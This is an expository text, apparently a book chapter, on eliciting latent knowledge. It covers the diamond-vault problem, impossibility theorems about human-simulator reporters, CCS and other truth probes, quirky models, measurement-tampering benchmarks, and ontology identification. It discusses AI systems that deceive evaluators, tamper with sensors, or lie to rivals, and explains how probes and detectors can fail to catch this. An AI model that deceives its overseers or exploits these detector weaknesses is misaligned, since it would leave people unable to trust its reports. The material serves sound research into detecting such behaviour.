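*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the vault problem using *causal influence diagrams*. These are Bayes nets in which the usual chance variables describe the environment, with added decision variables for the agent's choices and utility variables for its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

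For the vault, let $Y$ be whether the diamond is there, $C$ the video, $E$ the evaluator's verdict, $D$ the agent's answer and $U$ the reward. The diamond affects the video, and the video affects both the verdict and the answer. The reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from $Y$ to $U$, because the evaluator sees the diamond only through the camera. A new kind of robbery would be a distribution shift, because it would change how some of the variables behave.

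An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. If the agent has observed $o$ and its model of the world gives probabilities $P_A$, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \geq P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every other answer } y'.$$

A football referee who repeats a trusted linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules accurate linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes.

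Now suppose that someone opens the vault after every training case, so that the feedback is always correct. The expected reward for answering $y$ is then $P_A(Y = y \mid o)$, so the honest answer has the highest expected reward, even if the agent is wrong about the world. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is there, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4.

The result also holds when the feedback contains random errors. If the evaluator reverses one verdict in ten, "yes" earns 0.58 on average and "no" earns 0.42, so the honest answer still earns more. But the result requires that all correct answers earn the same reward and that all wrong answers are treated the same. An owner worried about theft might subtract 2 for a false "yes". Then "yes" would earn $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ on average, and the best answer would be "no", even though the agent thinks "yes"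 is more likely.

A further theorem gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers are the same. The agent must be capable enough, and its observations must determine the right answer with certainty, which real sensors rarely allow. Friedl and colleagues phrase the second condition as being "in a position to correctly guess", and prove that the two versions are equivalent. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect the environment, apart from its reward. This assumption suits a reporter that answers questions about recordings better than one whose answers decide what the vault does next.

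### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The discussion so far concerns which answers earn the most reward in training. A human simulator earns the same reward during training, so Friedl and colleagues ask what can happen afterwards. They call the simulator an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator need not be human, and prove two results about it.

The first is about predictable mistakes. If the agent can predict that the evaluator will accept a certain kind of fake, saying "yes" to those fakes gets more reward than saying "no". An agent that always chooses the best-rewarded answer must therefore say "yes", so it can't be honest. The result holds, but it treats an agent as dishonest if even one of its answers is, and it covers only agents that get the highest possible reward. If predictable mistakes affect one training case in 100, an honest agent can still be right on the other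 99, and the theorem doesn't show whether real training would stop at such an agent.

The proof also has a gap. Its argument that the agent doesn't believe its own answer relies on a theorem about agents that perform well under every possible distribution shift. But the formal statement requires the agent to perform well only on training distributions, usually a much smaller set.

The second result, which gives the paper its title, assumes perfect feedback in training. Its proof goes like this:

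1. Consider two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer that the evaluator would accept.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation, where the best answers differ.
4. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore does perfectly in training but answers dishonestly in that situation.
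5. If the training method is *indifferent* between agents that do perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

The steps are sound if the agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes in step 3, as the proof assumes. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The conclusion is therefore that developers may get a simulator if they can't rule one out. The theorem's main contribution is to prove that perfect feedback in training alone can't rule one out.

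The abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based method which depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a method can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. In Section 4, giving each concept its own part of the network left only the intended driving map, although the training still used only labels. A similar restriction that excluded every evaluation simulator would not contradict the theorem, and neither would the penalties in the 2021 report, which were meant to avoid indifference. The theorem also doesn't quantify the risk. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 and with one that never does.

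Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share variables, so "the diamond" means the same thing to both. This assumption makes the negative result more striking, because the difficulty arises even when no translation is needed, but it makes the positive results less useful for the vault, where finding the right translation is a large part of the task. They acknowledge the limitation and ask what an honest answer would be if the question corresponded to nothing in the agent's model.

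### A translation that makes the labels come out true

Avoiding human simulators would not be enough to get the right translator. Training rewards a reporter for matching people's labels, so any reading of the predictor's variables that makes those labels true can earn that reward. Putnam's permutations (Section 7) similarly made sentences true under the wrong reading.

Many wrong readings of a predictor's variables can fit the same labels. A predictor with ten yes-or-no variables can be in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. If people label 100 of those states, $2^{924}$ different yes-or-no functions of the variables agree with every label. One of them might return "the diamond is there" whenever the lights are on and the door is shut, if that matches the labels. Most of these functions are very complicated, and a penalty on complexity would remove them. But the penalty might not leave the right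 one, because "the door is shut" is as simple as "the diamond is on its pedestal" and may fit the training cases just as well.

One response is to study what the predictor's parts compute, and train the reporter on those findings as well as on answers about the diamond. Researchers could also follow each variable from when it first appears in training. Both would give evidence about the predictor that the labels don't contain. But this approach needs much better tools for understanding networks than people had in 2021, and a reporter trained on the findings would learn any mistake the researchers made consistently.

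The reporter is meant to translate what the predictor represents, so if the predictor is wrong about the diamond, the reporter should repeat the error. Training the reporter to be right about the world would push it towards making its own inferences, and people would then learn less about what the predictor represents.

### Can easy cases ever be enough?

Labels on easy cases can't by themselves guarantee that a reporter will answer hard cases correctly. For any hard case, there are two concepts that agree on every easy case and disagree on the hard one. The labels fit both, so only a reporter that refuses to answer is certain to avoid a mistake. The same problem arises in learning to tell cats from dogs using a finite set of pictures. People and networks still manage that well enough, because they don't treat all concepts that fit the examples as equally likely. So a reporter might still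 learn to answer hard cases from labels combined with a suitable bias.

A more ambitious argument tries to show that a guaranteed method would be implausibly powerful. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that never says "yes" wrongly and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside its training data. One could add the new cases to the data, retrain and repeat. Unless progress stalled, the reporter would eventually handle every case, including some that require a decision about what people care about.

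If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules, every organ would work, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. It's unclear whether such a dog is healthy. The same change wouldn't harm a diamond. To tell when a concept still applies, the reporter would have to learn why people care about dogs and diamonds, and it seems odd that it could learn this from simple questions about where things are.

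But repeating the process adds no information, so the result can't be better than the best possible inference from the original labels. The process can also keep improving the reporter forever without making it much more useful. If a reporter can judge texts of up to 100,000 characters, the next version might judge those texts with one blank space added at the end, the one after that with two spaces, and so on. Errors also build up unless every round is guaranteed to add none. If each round has a 99.9% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is only about 37%.

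The reporter doesn't need to settle every case. It can answer "unclear" about the dog, and the vault can choose a plan for which the answer is plainly "yes". Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to clear cases, such as swapping the diamond for a fake, which is clearly theft. They don't require an answer about a thief who replaces its atoms one by one over many years. This means the reporter doesn't have to extend every concept perfectly, but the human simulator is still a problem because it gives a wrong answer about the fake.

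### How likely is the worst case?

The obvious objection to this approach is that real training doesn't look for the worst reporter that fits the data. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real network will reason with a tidy Bayes net, and they accept counterexamples that may be unlikely. They do so because a method that works for today's systems could fail soon after AI becomes better than people at important tasks, perhaps with little warning. They also expected simple worst cases to be quicker to study than messy real ones. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or in understanding why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues' formal statement is progress in understanding the difficulty, but it doesn't include a solution.

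A counterexample shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is, and calling the failure "worst-case" doesn't show that it is rare. Most of the digit-adding networks in Section 4 learned the wrong digits, but none did once they had to read each digit separately. Whether training finds the intended variable can depend heavily on such details, so researchers have to test it for each kind of system. They have started to do this by trying to read out what language models represent as true, which the next section covers.

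Experiments of this kind can create the vault's last row on purpose. Friedl and colleagues suggest using computer code with faults too subtle for a human engineer to notice. A team could train a model on the engineer's labels for easy programs, then test it on programs in which the team had planted such faults. If the model called those programs correct, it would be behaving like a simulator of the engineer. If it found the faults, that would be encouraging, but it could still be simulating a more careful engineer, like the observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. The team can't plant faults that nobody understands, which are the ones that worry the vault's owner.

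## A 'true' direction in a language model: what probes find

In the vault example, people's labels fitted both a reporter that translates the predictor's variables and one that simulates the people. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. They searched a language model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the researchers expected few other features of the model to follow this rule.

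### Answering every question both ways

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a list of yes-or-no questions and writes out both answers to each. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The language model processes both texts. A linear probe then turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training changes only the probe, and reduces the average over all questions of

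$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence and is small only when the probe gives at least one of the answers a low probability. The table shows both terms for several possible probes on the question about cats.

| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
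|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Favours "No" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The undecided probe would have a loss of zero without the confidence term, as would the probe that rejects both answers without the consistency term. The final answer depends on the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 for the probe in the first row, so it answers "Yes". The probe in the last row has the same loss but answers "No", so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one, which still requires some labels.

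The two texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could detect that instead of truth. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose each activation were just two numbers, the first being 1 for "Yes" and $-1$ for "No", and the second 1 for a true text and $-1$ for a false one. If "Yes" is the right answer to a question about cats and the wrong answer to one about snakes, the "Yes" texts have activations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with an average of $(1, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which still show whether each text is true but no longer show its last word. But if "Yes" were the right answer to every question, the average would be $(1, 1)$, and subtracting it would remove the information about truth as well.

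Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own preferred answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction that made both answers equally common. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, a series of wrongly answered questions came before each new one. The wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method that tracks truth should stay accurate in this way, but the wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

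### Anything that flips with the answer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that nothing in the loss singles out truth. Take any property $h$ of a question that is either 0 or 1, and let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0,$$

which is the best possible loss. Twenty questions have $2^{20}$ possible sets of answers, more than a million, and every one of them achieves it. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that one can reverse any probe's answers on any chosen questions without changing its loss, if the loss includes a small correction that makes it symmetric.

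These theorems allow the probe to compute anything, whereas a linear probe can find only what the activations already contain in a suitable form. The team therefore planted distractors. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative, and then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random. For a positive review with "Shed", the features look like this:

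| Feature | Text says "positive" | Text says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 1 | 0 |
| The text ends in "Shed" | 1 | 1 |
| "Positive" with "Shed", or "negative" with "Banana" | 1 | 0 |

A probe for "Shed" alone would give both texts the same value and do badly on consistency. The feature in the last row flips with the answer, as truth does. Truth is also a combination of this kind, since the statement is true when it matches the review, so the feature is a less odd thing for a model to represent than it seems.

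Without the extra word, the probes classified the reviews well. With it, the accuracy of CCS and two standard methods of finding groups in data fell to 50%. The standard methods mostly sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. CCS's results varied between the 50 random starting points, and a substantial number of its probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the extra word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, so this result doesn't prove that they had found a variable for Alice's beliefs. Their third version avoids this problem by leaving out Alice's answer to the final question. In its examples, she sorted texts by topic correctly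 except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer.

CCS seems to find whatever is most prominent, and its consistency rule may contribute little. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that picks the direction along which the data vary most and ignores consistency, agreed with CCS far more often than their accuracies would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS tacitly assumes the most prominent difference must be knowledge once the difference in the last word has been removed.

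Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. A model that predicts text from the internet can use a separate variable for what each political group, culture or famous person believes, and each of these variables would take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Probes trained with labels did well in all the team's experiments, but the owner of the vault needs answers where labels are unavailable or wrong.

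### When would it be a belief?

Respecting negation is only a small part of what people expect of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it tracks the truth, at least on matters where the model is in a position to know.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements fit together, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should.
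- *Uniformity*: the same representation works across different subjects and contexts.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

The feature built from "Banana" and "Shed" is coherent under negation, but its accuracy is no better than chance. A variable for Alice's opinion could be coherent and, if Alice is well informed, accurate too, but it would fail on uniformity when the prompt mentioned someone else. CCS trains only for coherence, and only for coherence under negation.

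Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't transfer well to language models. For example, an experimenter can ask a person for a probability $x$ and pay $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement is true and $1 - x^2$ if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents from claiming certainty, so they do best by reporting their actual confidence. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and change all of its activations.

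Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that a system trained only to predict the next word could have beliefs. People who make the common objection that it can't are inferring how the system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people still track the truth about many things because it helps. A model might track the truth for the same reason. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets the four conditions.

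### A model that errs only for Bob

Testing a probe for truth requires a model that represents the right answer but gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Training rewarded the right answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. For addition questions, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

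In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions were applied to Bob's hardest. This resembles having labels only for cases that people can judge. The measure was again the AUC, this time for ranking true cases above false ones. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between these scores each method recovered on average.

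| Method | Training cases | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both answers, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between average true and false activations, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The best method reached an AUC of 0.79. It recovered 89% of the gap when the questions for Bob were no harder than those for Alice. So the model often still had a truth variable in contexts where its answers were false, and probes trained only on truthful contexts could read it.

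The last two rows are discouraging for CCS. It uses no labels so that it can learn from the hard cases directly, but including them made it much worse. Its results also depended on the wording of the prompts. On one model, varying the prompt style lowered its share from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on both answers fell only from 87% to 83%.

The layer also affected what a probe tracked. In Alice's contexts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels don't distinguish between them. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's contexts, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe does nearly as well as on the best one, a choice that requires no labels from Bob's contexts.

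These models may be easier to read than one that had learned to mislead people by itself, because the training that taught them Bob's mistakes also taught them the right answers for Alice. Most of the fine-tuning also changed the weights only slightly. When the team adjusted all the weights, the best share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

### Several sensors, all of them fallible

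*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the vault in which all the sensors can be wrong at once. A short Python program puts a diamond in a list called the vault, and a protector and a robber then take actions that may remove it. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can fake all three, for instance by leaving a hard rock behind and changing the vault's printed description.

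A language model learns to predict the measurements. Part of its data is a trusted set of simple programs whose measurements always match the truth. The rest is untrusted, and the diamond is gone in a fifth of the untrusted cases with three positive measurements. The task is to tell these false positives from the real ones without seeing a true label for any untrusted case.

The obvious approach is to train a probe on the trusted set and hope that it carries over to the untrusted data. Some better methods also use the untrusted data. One trains a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering often falsifies one measurement but not another. This probe may also give a high score to successful tampering. Another method trains a probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted positives, on the theory that fakes will look less like the trusted cases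 than real untrusted positives do.

Roger and colleagues made three more benchmarks, and the results differed a good deal:

- On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's own verdicts conflict on whether they also came close to a probe trained on the true labels.
- In stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the probe for disagreement did best but remained far from perfect. Some simpler methods ranked fakes above real successes.
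- In an artificial task about editing texts, the same probe beat the baselines clearly but stayed well below the ceiling.
- In judging whether a program is correct when all its tests pass, no method improved much on the baselines. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The last two benchmarks contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind, which may explain part of the difference. In the last benchmark, the models also predicted the test results poorly, so they may not have represented the truth well enough for a detector to read it. None of the four benchmarks includes an AI that adapts its behaviour to avoid the detector.

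### Harder tests in 2026

Researchers now have more methods than in 2023, but the problem of prominence remains. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and others that learn from labelled easy cases, on two Llama 3.1 models. Each method had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten points.

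On statements from a fact-checking website, every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, all the methods except those that averaged many directions found by PCA still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. Tests on maths problems alone would not have revealed this.

Real data may also contain very few false or dangerous cases. The team trained methods on sequences of computer commands, either 99% or all of which were safe, and tested whether the methods ranked malicious sequences below safe ones. Almost none exceeded an AUC of 0.75. The exception was a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is greater, labelled true or false. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

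The example of cats and snakes suggests that CCS should fail when the training answers are all correct or all wrong, because subtracting the average also removes the information about truth. CCS did fail when every maths solution in training was correct. But when every solution was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

A good method should also give uncertain scores when a question has no factual answer. When political value statements were mixed with the maths problems, even methods that classified the maths well gave the political statements about equally confident scores. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy cases to CCS, helped in only some of these tests.

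### A probe that was nearly always wrong

A truth probe can also score far below chance, which does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt sets a flag to 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the flag's value and tell a rival the opposite. One language model, trained with rewards for playing this way, answered every rival falsely. A final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

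With allies, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always the same, so the training labels can't distinguish them. With rivals, they are always opposite. For any probe trained on allies alone,

$$\text{AUC for the truth} + \text{AUC for the required answer} = 1.$$

The probe that scored 0.006 as a detector of truth therefore scored 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, it scored 1.000 in all three training runs.

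The improvement may be partly due to the second probe having about twice as many examples. The probe couldn't have computed the truth from the required answer and the listener's role, since that requires multiplying the two, which a linear probe can't do. But it might be reading a copy of the flag from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so it doesn't replicate the main result.

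The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the variable. In the model that always deceived rivals, pushing the activations along the second probe's direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful at the strengths tested. The direction did very well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition but showed almost no sign of meeting their use condition.

Testing a probe on new conversations with allies would not have exposed the fault. In a related experiment, two probes were right about every ally in such a test but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model whose deception has gone unnoticed. Using an earlier layer may help, as Mallen and colleagues found. For every probe Jayabahu plotted that failed this way at the last layer, the same kind of probe scored 1.000 on rivals at some earlier layer.

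### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) changes the training rather than working with the activations. Each training case comes with a description of how good its evaluator is. After training, people ask the model for answers that would satisfy an excellent evaluator. In the terms of the vault example, the model may still become a human simulator, but this method is meant to let people choose which human it simulates.

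In one experiment, a model judged a user's answers to one-digit additions, and some evaluators rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. When trained without descriptions of the evaluators, it wrongly agreed in 47.9% of cases and was right in 51.5%. When trained with descriptions and then asked to answer for an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement, it wrongly agreed in 21.6% and was right in 73.8%. Random descriptions brought no improvement. The averages for the method combine six training runs in which it worked and three in which it failed.

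The rewards explain much of the benefit. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator. If all levels of strictness were equally common, accepting earned 1 on average, so a model that didn't know the evaluator had no reason to prefer the truth. A model that did know could learn to reject wrong answers for the stricter half of the evaluators. It then had to extend that policy only slightly, to an evaluator stricter than those.

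A second experiment had no good evaluators to generalize from. The team trained a model on politically slanted news articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model scored 82.0% before any training on the slanted articles, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

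## Diamonds after a change of physics: keeping a referent when the model changes

Each probe in the last section was specific to one trained model. If developers replace the model, the new one may arrange its variables differently, and the direction that meant "true" may no longer mean anything. A system's goal can break in the same way if its designers defined the goal over a variable in a model that the system later replaces.

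The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary AI, described in *Ontology identification*, that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

### Counting objects of type 6

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their AI represents each atom as an object with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI's goal is a short piece of code that counts the objects numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects numbered 6.

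Then the AI runs experiments that reveal nuclei and electrons. The programmers would want it to conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and to count those instead. But the new model contains no objects of type 6. The code finds only protons, neutrons and electrons in a diamond, so it returns zero for every plan. The programmers never specified which arrangement of protons should replace type 6, because they didn't know that protons existed.

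They could instead have allowed the AI to consider only worlds made of atoms. *Ontology identification* argues that this would also fail. The AI would still have to explain its experiments, and the simplest explanation left is a giant computer, made of old-fashioned atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the nonexistent world around this computer.

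Letting the AI consider both kinds of world doesn't help. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99.9% to the world of nuclei and 0.1% to the world with the giant computer. One plan makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond, but only if the world consists of nuclei. Another makes one tonne, but only if the giant computer exists. The code counts no diamond in the world of nuclei, so it calculates an expected value of 0 tonnes for the first plan and 0.001 tonnes for the second. The AI chooses the second plan, even though the AI is 99.9% sure that this plan will produce nothing.

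An AI's model of diamonds can change without any new physics. An AI with limited computing power would represent most things at several levels, for example as wings when it designs aircraft and as atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about matter.

Programmers who know nuclear physics can write a better definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, counts any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. This includes carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen. Someone who knew only whole atoms never had to decide whether carbon-14 should count. *Ontology identification* compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some of the parts of a human mind but not all. Part of the translation is therefore a decision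 about values, which the new physics doesn't settle. An AI could ask its programmers about such cases, as long as its definition of "programmer" doesn't also depend on type-6 objects.

### Caring about things nobody observes

A goal defined over camera images would survive a change of physics, because the images keep their format. But an AI with such a goal could satisfy it by showing its camera pictures of diamonds, much like the AI in the vault.

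In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are also about things in the world rather than observations. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are *latent variables* that a person's model of the world infers from what they see and hear. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even if she will never find out. This is different from wanting to believe that he is. If an AI showed people pictures of possible worlds to rank, it might learn only that they dislike seeing mass graves in the news. It could then improve its ratings by keeping massacres out of the news.

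Watching what people do doesn't solve this, because we can't learn from a person's choices how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

The latent variables also belong to a model that may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. If the AI adopts her model, it will make her mistakes, but if it uses a better model, it may have no variable for what she cares about. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for an AI to use.

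### A corridor with one more cell

An early proposal for moving a goal between models came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states, and the agent has the same actions and sensors in both. He looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. The new state's value is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

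$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t).$$

A good map lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back with a second map $\psi$. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ describe the effect of action $x$ in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the sensors show in each state. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise

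$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. (His printed formula has an extra map in the two sensor terms, which makes the dimensions disagree. This version follows his description in words.)

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten searches sent the middle cell to the second or third old cell with roughly equal probability. The table shows what this map does to the original goal, and to a second goal under which each step to the right is worth one more point.

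| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value, if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, if each step right adds a point | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Value, if the steps were equal | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

The translation preserves the original goal exactly but slightly distorts the second, because a step near the middle is now worth half as much as a step near either end. Colthurst (2013) had raised a stronger version of this objection. He argued that if an agent that knew of ten positions on a line discovers that there are a hundred, the translated values will form a staircase, with each run of ten positions worth the same. A reader replied that the map can smooth the steps by spreading its probabilities. It does this in the corridor, but only partly. Colthurst would rather choose among the possible translations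 with a prior that favours smooth, symmetrical and simple goals, but somebody has to supply that prior, and he admits that mathematics can only help so far with this.

The method also relies entirely on how states behave. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond and another for a perfect fake, both produce the same picture, and no action changes either. Swapping them changes no term in the formula, so the method may transfer the diamond's value to the fake. This is the same ambiguity as in the colour circle of Section 7. An action that affected the two states differently, such as a scratch test, would remove the ambiguity.

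De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and he left continuous models and changes in sensors for future work.

### A variable that any good model must contain

Wentworth used the example of trees to suggest why a referent might survive a change of model. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so a mind with a very different model would still have reason to notice the pattern. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who could equally be one agent before and after its model changes.

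Both agents predict the same data, which come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither part carries any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough on its own to work out $\Lambda$.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0,$$

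where $H$ is the entropy from Section 1.

With two parts, redundancy means that one can recover $\Lambda$ when either part is missing. With more parts, recovering $\Lambda$ with any one part missing is a weaker requirement than recovering it from each part alone. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes the weaker version, under which 999 rolls of a biased die are enough to replace 1,000. The 2025 theorem requires each part to suffice alone, so to apply it one would group the rolls into two large batches.

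Temperature is the standard example. Two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and we can measure it in either chunk. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

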